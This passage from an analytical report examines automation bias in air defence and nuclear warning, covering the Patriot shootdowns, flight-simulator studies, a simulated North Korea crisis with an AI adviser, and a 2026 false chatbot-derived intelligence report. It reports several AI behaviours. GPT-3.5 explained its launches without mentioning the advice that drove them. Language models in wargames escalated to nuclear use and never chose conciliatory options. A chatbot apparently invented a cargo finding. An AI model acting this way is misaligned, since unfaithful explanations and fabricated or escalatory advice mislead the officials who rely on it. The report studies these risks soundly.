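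The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's finding that more than a few pilots had to manoeuvre hard and radio for help after Patriot radars locked on to them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as a top concern in his last email home. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier, killing him.

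Hawley recounts that by then some batteries had begun keeping their launchers on standby while staying in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, which has its own seeker for the end of the flight, searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead.

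The order that released the missile sounded like preparation, and the man who gave it did not think he was approving a shot. Until then, standby had seemed to turn a level 6 system into a level 5 one, because nothing could fire until a person acted.

US Central Command described the error differently. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that both batteries told the command centre they had detected a missile, and that the staff believed they had to respond quickly. If Hawley is right about the interference, one cause could have misled both batteries, since both used Patriot radars and software. The second report would then not have been independent confirmation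 of the first, though it may have looked like it.

### Why the crews fired

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed unreliable IFF, poor sharing of data between air-defence systems, and a way of operating Patriot that did not suit the war. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions.

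A rare error can still make up a large share of a system's decisions. Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, but American batteries made only 11 engagements, and two of them (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes killed three allies. The other nine engagements were against real missiles, none of which caused coalition casualties or damage. An operator who trusted every missile warning that led to a shot would therefore have been right about four times in five.

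The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very few ways to check the software. The plane's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

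It is therefore not obvious that this crew showed automation bias, as they had no second sensor to ignore. The software's criteria were very broad because its designers had drawn on many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had studied Iraq's weapons, they might still have had a reason to doubt the alert, as Petrov did when he saw only five missiles. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

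Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and training and battle procedures did not cover it. Officials tended to dismiss human errors in tests as training problems to be fixed later, and most went unfixed. They also assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but never tested whether operators could. The Defense Science Board found a similar history with IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

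Training did not prepare Patriot crews for the task they faced. The Army's own board of inquiry, whose classified report Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but found that their training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. The two judgements are compatible, because the crew had completed a course that did not teach the skill they needed that night. The Army also tended to post inexperienced people to the battery van and the battalion command post, where decisions to fire are made or supervised. According to Hawley, the Army had cut both training and the experience level of its crews after 1991.

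Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and requested Hawley's study, was most worried about crews' attention. He asked how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what it means.

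Training explains the two shootdowns better than boredom does. Both crews noticed the supposed missile and reacted fast. Long hours of watching may have left them with a poor grasp of what else was in the sky and forced them to work out the situation in the last minute. But a fully alert crew with the same training might also have fired.

Hawley says he foresaw much of this in a 1992 paper that warned the Army about relying on automatic mode, and that an Army investigator later told him it had "predicted everything that happened". The 1992 version was unpublished and the account is his own, but Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, discussed the subject publicly nine years before the war. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

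### Why supervising takes more skill than operating

It is tempting to think that a more automated system needs less skilled operators. Hawley argues the opposite. Designers automate the tasks that they can describe in rules, and leave people the rest. Hawley and colleagues explain this with a scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who divided human work into three kinds:

- Skill-based work is practised action that needs little thought, such as entering a command.
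- Rule-based work applies a known procedure to a familiar situation.
- Knowledge-based work is reasoning about a situation for which no rule exists.

Automation takes over much of the skill-based and rule-based work and leaves the operator with the knowledge-based work, which is the hardest to teach and to do in a hurry. In the Tornado case, the rule was to fire at an incoming anti-radiation missile that did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The knowledge-based task was to judge whether an object that met the software's criteria might be a friendly plane with a broken transmitter.

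To answer such questions, an operator needs to understand both the battle and how the software classifies targets. Operators learn some of this when they handle every target manually, but they get less practice when they supervise a machine. Hawley therefore wanted training built on difficult cases, with feedback from experts, followed by years in the same job. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he cites research finding that even ordinary competence in such work takes several years of full-time effort. He argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, because the crew will approve whatever the machine proposes.

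The evidence that poor training contributed to the shootdowns is stronger than the evidence that better training would have prevented them. Neither Hawley nor the inquiries compared expert and ordinary crews facing the same false track. By 2017 Hawley doubted that training could make people reliable supervisors of a fast, complex system, and called this an unreasonable expectation in many respects. More expertise would probably have helped the tactical director, who misunderstood how the system worked. It would probably have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less, if they had only ten seconds to act.

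### Does the Navy do it better?

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort the causes of automation bias into three levels. The first is the user's knowledge of the system and trust in it and in themselves. Their example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, whose name and marketing led some drivers to expect more than it could do. The second is technical design, including how a system fails and what it shows its user. Airbus, for instance, sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing lets pilots override its warnings, and both approaches have led to crashes when crews did not understand what the automation was doing. The third is the organisation's training, procedures and staffing.

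The Patriot shootdowns had causes at all three levels. The tactical director misunderstood the system's mode, the designers had set broad criteria, and the Army had taught crews to trust the machine. But Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns mainly as an organisational failure. They compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes. Both systems can identify threats and fire automatically, but the Army and Navy use them differently.

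| | Army Patriot in 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| People judging a track | Two in a van, linked to a battalion post | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Automatic identification | One mode for the whole task | Three functions that crews can switch on separately |
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement as the default | People decide, even when automatic functions are on |
| What training stressed | Reacting quickly and trusting the system | Equipment may fail, and the watch team is responsible |

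The comparison shows that crews can develop different habits with similar machines, but not that the Navy's habits prevent shootdowns. Aegis crews have also fired on the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes did so in 1988, and a US Navy cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the crew mistook the jet for a Houthi missile and that both aviators ejected safely. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system tracked in comparable conditions, so accident counts cannot show which service does better.

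Patriot and Aegis differ in design as well as organisation. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it, whereas Aegis crews can automate one part of the task and do another themselves. Time also matters, though Kahn and colleagues leave time pressure and stress outside their framework. A 1991 Navy training manual that they quote warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A ship's crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado.

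Patriot's own history is better evidence that organisation matters. In the 1980s the Army told crews to keep the system out of automatic mode, but by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default. The hardware had changed by then, but the Army had also come to trust the system more. It later developed a larger fire coordination centre modelled on the combat information centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. When the centre and new software were tested in 2006, Hawley's team still saw errors like those of 2003 far too often. The test crews had been badly prepared, so the result is weak evidence against the centre itself, but it suggests that a better control room cannot make up for poor training.

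### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot crews in combat, first responded to White's death by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission. The restriction protected pilots but increased the risk that crews would fail to fire at a real missile. It did no harm in Iraq only because no more missiles came.

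The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe that prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. The standby arrangement had been an indirect attempt at the same control. The Army also added oversight to firing decisions, included situations like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong.

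The Army made less progress on changes that needed people's time. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school tested training that used difficult cases and expert instructors, with good results. Units then bought the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Soldiers still changed jobs before they became experts. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's director of testing as saying that the latest Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

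The Patriot force remains under strain. Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reports that the Army describes it as its "most stressed force element" and plans to add four battalions. The new battalions should eventually ease the load, but the Army will first have to find and train crews, which could spread its experienced operators more thinly.

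### From a missile battery to a warning centre

Patriot could fire by itself, whereas a nuclear warning system can only alert people. In such a system, a false track like the one over Karbala would lead to a report, a conference and a search for confirmation from other sensors. Warning crews also have more reason to hesitate, because they know that a false report could contribute to a nuclear war. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, thought a missile was heading for their own radar, and Army doctrine encouraged them to shoot early.

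The Tornado case nevertheless applies fairly well to nuclear warning, because people seem to have made the decision to fire. They had one machine's classification, no independent evidence and at most a minute to decide, and they had been trained to trust the system. A nuclear warning officer could be in the same position if AI merged all her data into one assessment.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not know what his order would set off, and that part of the case applies to nuclear warning too. At Serpukhov-15, the computer had probably sent its alert up the chain of command before Petrov gave his opinion. An officer supervising an AI warning system would need to know exactly what it had already passed on, to whom, and what her next command would set off.

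Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust a system, which would be harder in a warning centre. Patriot crews faced nine real missiles in a month, whereas warning crews can practise with true alarms only in simulation. Every alarm they saw outside simulation would be false, so they would learn only to doubt the system.

Engineers took the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from software designed to fight off a nuclear attack in nearly empty space, and put it into a system that had to work among friendly aircraft. A similar mismatch could arise if data processed for the Golden Dome missile shield reached nuclear warning crews. Missile defenders can accept some false alarms because wasting an interceptor is usually less harmful than letting a warhead through. Officers advising a president on whether to launch nuclear weapons need much stricter criteria, and would have to test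 the software against them before relying on it.

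## A simulated nuclear crisis in which the AI adviser is wrong

Inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns found that the Army had trained crews to trust their system, but could not show what the same crews would have done without it. An experiment can test the effect of a machine's advice by giving it to some people and not to others. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga describes an experiment he ran for his undergraduate thesis, which simulated a nuclear crisis. When an AI adviser that had always been right recommended a first strike on weak evidence, 31 per cent of the participants who had the adviser launched, compared with 9 per cent of those who had none. The sample was small and few participants were experts, so it matters whether the result fits earlier research, much of which was about flying.

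### Students and pilots with a computer aid

In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing the same task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

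Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events (errors of omission), compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

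Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. That would justify using it if all mistakes were equally serious. But in a warning centre, a system could improve a crew's overall accuracy and still make the crew more likely to pass on a false report of an attack.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94. To find out why people followed it anyway, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. She told them how reliable each source was, and most chose the more reliable one. As a group, they had no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had acted without checking the gauges, rather than read them and disbelieved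 them. This suggests that a warning officer's screen should show the raw evidence as prominently as the software's assessment, along with how reliable each has been.

Professional pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message. Researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember seeing signs they expected but that had not been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes reported a descent that never happened.

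Adding a second person did not help either. Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each one had a reliable effect. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they still missed as many unannounced events. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it affects experts and teams too. Skitka's result is consistent with this, because even the students who knew about the errors followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

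A machine's pattern of failures also affects how closely people watch it. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant version were much worse at noticing its failures. This supports the idea that Oko's poor record helped Petrov. However, the difference disappeared when people only had to monitor the system. An officer whose only job was to check the AI might therefore stay alert, at least for a while, but one who also had to answer telephones and brief superiors would be more likely to miss its errors.

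### Five crises with North Korea

Burga applied these ideas to a situation like Petrov's. He studied behavioural decision sciences at Brown University, according to his profile at IAPS, a policy institute he later joined. His 113 participants each went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea.

In each crisis, participants saw 25 warning indicators. One might read "no abnormalities", while another might describe a sudden near-silence in communications that could mean North Korea was preparing an attack. Participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first, which left about four seconds per indicator if they read them all.

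Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military and nuclear data, but Burga controlled its contents. The assessment used the same 25 indicators, so it contained no secret information.

The first four crises were training, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome every time for one group, but for another it failed once, reporting a very high risk in a plainly calm crisis. In the fifth crisis, the test, the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI estimated the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

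| Group | AI's record in training | Launched in the test | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 3% to 23% |
| Reliable AI | Right 4 times out of 4 | 11 of 35 | 31.4% | 19% to 48% |
| AI that had failed once | Right 3 times out of 4 | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 4% to 21% |

Burga's summary gives only percentages, but the counts here are the only whole numbers that produce them and add up to 113. The last column shows the approximate range of launch rates among similar people taking the same test that would be compatible with each result.

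The AI's estimate of a 67 per cent chance of attack may have mattered as much as its advice to strike. Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate would have been slightly above that threshold. Participants with the reliable AI raised their own estimates substantially. Even if the AI's estimate had been correct, a strike would have had a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war with a country that was not about to attack.

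### How strong the result is

If the reliable AI had made no difference, a gap this large between that group and the group without AI would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. That is just under the usual threshold of 5 in 100, and it would have been about 6 in 100 if one of the eleven people who launched had held back. The true increase in launches could be anywhere from about 3 to 40 percentage points.

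The group whose AI had failed once also launched far less often than the group with the reliable AI, which adds to the evidence. Together, the two comparison groups launched 7 times out of 78, and a gap this large between their combined rate and the reliable-AI group's would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. A perfect record therefore probably made people more willing to follow the AI, but the experiment cannot show that it tripled the launch rate.

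Burga also concludes that seeing one failure "inoculated" people against automation bias, and recommends simulating AI failures when training nuclear operators. Hawley similarly called for training Patriot crews on difficult cases. The evidence that seeing a failure protects people is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. The launch rates of 9.1 and 8.8 per cent are almost the same, but with so few people in the study, an AI that had failed once might still raise the launch rate by as much as 14 percentage points.

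It is also unclear what the participants learned from the failure. In training they saw the AI exaggerate the danger of a calm crisis, and in the test it made the same kind of mistake. Practice with that failure might not prepare an operator for a different one, such as an AI that misses an attack. The test had no case in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so participants may have learned when to doubt the AI (calibrated trust), or they may simply have stopped listening to it (algorithm aversion). Algorithm aversion would be dangerous during a real attack.

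One failure should only slightly change an estimate of a machine's reliability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to judge a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the rate. Four successes out of four give an estimated reliability of 5/6, or 83 per cent, and three out of four give 4/6, or 67 per cent. The launch rate fell much further, from 31 to 9 per cent. This strong reaction may have been justified if participants recognised the same mistake, but it could also reflect a general loss of trust. Repeating the experiment with some correct but surprising warnings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

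Burga acknowledges several other weaknesses. About 68 per cent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, only 7 per cent knew much about nuclear security, and the average age was 27. The main result also depends on a single test crisis, and a different set of indicators might have changed it. Repeating the experiment with experts would be feasible, since *Human vs. Machine* recruited 107 national security experts for a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. A 2025 experiment with West Point cadets used a more military sample, though the cadets were not nuclear officers.

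The experiment also had no group with a human adviser. Participants might have followed a general with the same record just as often, in which case the experiment measured deference to advisers of any kind. AI would then be less of a special problem, but still not safe. A general can explain an assessment and answer questions about it, and one general's mistake would not be repeated at every command post, as an error in shared software could be.

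### Would a real leader defer less?

Burga argues that the effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Leaders might try harder to check the AI because so much would be at stake. They might also be more sceptical of AI than his participants, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But stress and heavy workloads tend to worsen automation bias. A real system might also analyse thousands of indicators that nobody could check in time, and its users might have seen it work for years rather than for four rounds.

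High stakes do not reliably prevent over-trust. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed their own lives were in danger, and they still trusted the software's classification. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling by holding some pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful, so reminding a president of his responsibility might achieve little.

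Reluctance to use nuclear weapons is a better reason to expect fewer launches. Even among participants with the reliable AI, 24 out of 35 refused to strike, and they faced only an imaginary war. Burga's participants could only launch or not launch, whereas a president could also put forces on alert, call the other government or wait for more intelligence. Some of the eleven who launched might have chosen one of these instead. Raising the alert level would also be risky because, as Burga notes, the other side might see it as preparation for an attack and respond in kind.

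The experiment resembles intelligence analysis more than missile warning, because participants had to judge whether North Korea was about to attack, not whether missiles were already in the air. An American president with such a forecast would normally have more than 105 seconds to decide, and the policy of launch under attack would not require an American strike before the enemy launched. The time limit is similar to the decision window in a submarine attack, but a second sensor might confirm or contradict a warning of a submarine attack. A forecast based on enemy communications and troop movements is harder to check.

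For these reasons, the 31 per cent launch rate is a poor guide to how often a president would order a strike. The rise in participants' own estimates of the risk is more relevant to a warning centre. For instance, if an AI's assessment raises an analyst's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, the analyst may pass on the higher number as their own judgement. Others on the conference call might then treat the AI and the analyst as two sources when they are one. The work of Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that long experience with an accurate system would probably increase this risk.

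### Language models in the leader's chair

Burga also gave his survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each for each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the test crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now obsolete and the samples were tiny, so these rates are mostly of historical interest.

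In explaining five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 described the warning data as high-risk and did not mention the AI's advice, although it had never launched on the same data without that advice. An official who asked a model like this to justify a recommendation could get a plausible explanation that had little to do with how the model reached that recommendation. The result also shows how one AI system's error can spread to another that reads its output. Burga therefore recommends running several advisers separately and training them differently, so that agreement among them is some evidence that they are right.

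Other researchers have let language models play the leaders of countries. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and in some cases used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies, ran a similar test with newer models. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, he ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the games.

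Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as writing that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all games. When one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight conciliatory options available, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When they de-escalated, they presumably switched to a less severe attack or threat.

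These games are easy to overinterpret. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let AI decide on nuclear use, and that the greater danger is AI making people more likely to start a war, for example through miscalculation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise expects AI to matter mainly by changing how people think about escalation and risk. Both points are fair, but if the main danger is AI's influence on people, a model's tendencies matter more when it acts as an adviser. A model that routinely uses nuclear weapons when it plays a leader might also recommend them too readily to a real one.

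Payne's study cannot show whether that would happen or whether anyone would take the advice. As Computer Weekly points out, it did not directly examine automation bias in people. Burga did study people, but he wrote the adviser's output himself. He thinks developers could fairly easily train a model to be less aggressive, so a commercial model's behaviour in a game may be a poor guide to a system built for a military command.

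### Trusting AI when it agrees

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports the results of a workshop in which the European Leadership Network, a think tank, put people and an AI tool in the same simulated crisis. The participants, all members of the network's programme for younger leaders, included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups, and each group went through the crisis three times.

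In the first round, groups worked from intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussions. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added automated warnings about bias, which appeared before the group discussed each decision. The warnings pointed out where bias might enter, for example where a group might be assuming the worst about an adversary, but did not recommend any action.

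Participants trusted the AI selectively. Groups treated its output as confirmation when it matched their expectations; as one participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". They were more likely to set contradictory output aside than to investigate why it differed. Few groups described moments when someone would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would detect its errors. Participants thought people unsure of their own judgement might instead rely on the AI whatever it said.

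They also worried that if an AI gave a low probability of war, leaders might take risks they would otherwise avoid, believing they could still control the escalation. Burga tested only an exaggerated warning, so his experiment provides no evidence about the effect of reassuring forecasts.

The workshop provides qualitative evidence. Pogrebna and Paul do not say how many people took part, how often groups accepted or rejected the AI's output, or how the crisis ended in each round. Many of the findings are participants' opinions about how real leaders would behave, rather than records of what participants did. Every group also did the rounds in the same order with the same crisis, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice instead of the warnings about bias. The summary's claim that trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective" is therefore too strong.

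Selective trust is still plausible, and it may explain an apparent conflict with Burga's results. His participants followed an AI that contradicted the evidence on their screens, while the workshop groups tended to dismiss an AI that disagreed with them. Most of Burga's participants were not experts and probably had no firm view about what North Korea would do. The workshop participants worked on security or related subjects and already had views of their own. A president might therefore accept a false warning quickly if they already expected an attack, or reject a true one if they thought an attack unthinkable. Asking officials to write down their own estimates before they see the AI's would at least show how much it had changed their minds.

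## The false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had based the report on an answer from an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Unlike Burga's participants, who knew that an AI was advising them, the commanders who acted on the report apparently did not know that AI had been used. The incident involved no nuclear forces, and officials stopped the boarding in time. But it is a real example of the indirect route that Shanahan thinks people underestimate, in which AI-assisted intelligence shapes what leaders believe as a crisis begins.

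### What CNN reported

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the intelligence report "immediately set off alarm bells" as it circulated through the military. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts how the analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and inferred what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation, which they then called off.

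All of this comes from four anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces long passages of CNN's text, which show how many sources confirmed the main facts.

| Reported fact | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
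| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

At least three people therefore described the preparations in some detail. That makes it unlikely that one of them invented the episode, but they may all have heard about it from the same colleagues.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. In *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), an unnamed official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans and remains committed to rigorous verification of intelligence. Under that policy, officials would give the same answer whether the story was true or false. President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House on the day the story appeared, accusing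 them of "fake news", but did not say whether this story was the reason. China had not commented by the following day.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may matter little, because a former senior official quoted in Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

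The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement and probably too strong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which is easier to defend. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and the two countries quarrelled but did not fight. However, China had agreed to that search. An armed boarding at sea during a regional war would have been more dangerous, because the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have come to help.

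### How the error passed up the chain of command

The chatbot's answer merged at least two kinds of evidence. It is unclear whether the tool labeled the source of each claim. If it did, the analyst could have opened the manifest line or intercepted message behind the words "nuclear weapons program". The Maritime Executive says the chatbot made up its conclusion, while other accounts say only that it misidentified the cargo. A source label would expose an invented claim, because there would be nothing to link to. It would help less if the chatbot had misread a real entry, such as one for an industrial pump that also has uses in a weapons program, because catching that error takes someone who knows about cargo.

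The analyst could have caught the error next by comparing the chatbot's answer with the raw intelligence, but either did not do this or did it and agreed with the chatbot. The analyst then had AI write up the result. Caution can easily be lost at this stage, for example if "may be consistent with weapons components" becomes "is carrying weapons components". Nobody has said publicly whether that happened here, or whether the report gave any level of confidence. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated the report, so it probably did not disclose this, or not where readers would notice.

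A second analyst might have caught the mistake before the report went out, but no such review appears in the published accounts. A review would have helped only if the analyst had checked the report against the manifest and the intercepts. In Skitka's flight simulations, pairs of students made as many errors as individuals, and a colleague who read only the finished draft would have had even less information than those students had.

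Officials found the error when they looked more closely before the planned boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the use of AI, but this seems to be a misreading of CNN's text, in which that analyst wrote the report and unnamed officials found the problem. If those officials were following a rule that someone must re-examine the evidence before any such operation, the rule would probably catch the next error of this kind too. That is less likely if one of them just happened to be suspicious. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, which suggests that the military does not reliably catch them early.

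### What a standard format hides

Militaries use standard formats so that busy people can find what they need quickly. Readers also learn from experience how much to trust a document from its format. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. The readers had never seen the chatbot's answer and could not tell that this report differed from the others.

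An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose that 95 per cent of conventional reports are right, but one report in ten now rests on an unchecked chatbot answer, and only half of those are right. About 90 per cent of all reports are then right, so a reader who cannot tell the two kinds apart will reasonably give each one a 90 per cent chance of being right. That is far too high for the chatbot reports, which account for more than half of the errors.

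The analyst's own experience could be just as misleading. Suppose a chatbot examines 1,000 ships, one of which carries weapons components. It finds that ship but wrongly flags five others. It is right about 995 ships, and an analyst who mostly asked about ordinary cargo would have seen it succeed repeatedly. Yet only one in six of its flags is correct, and boarding parties are sent out on the basis of those flags.

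One remedy is to label AI-derived intelligence with the conclusions that came from a model, the evidence for them, and whether a person has checked that evidence. For example, a label might read, "A language model identified the cargo from the manifest and one intercept. No analyst has confirmed this." A label that read only "AI was used" would soon be of little use, because nearly every report could carry it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon's strategy is to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Such a label would also not show how AI was used. In the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst used AI both to decide what the cargo was and to format the text, and only the first use produced the false claim. Naming the model would also help officials find every other report that relied on it if it turned out to have a systematic fault.

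Even good labels have drawbacks. To protect their sources, intelligence agencies often hide how they obtained a message, so some readers still could not see the evidence. An analyst under pressure might tick "checked by a person" without checking. Commanders might also dismiss every labelled report, including true ones, which would replace over-trust with algorithm aversion.

### Was it automation bias?

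Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story easy to believe. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. In her experience, such officers do not ask where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it is. She thinks AI makes this worse by hiding where the data came from while increasing analysts' confidence.

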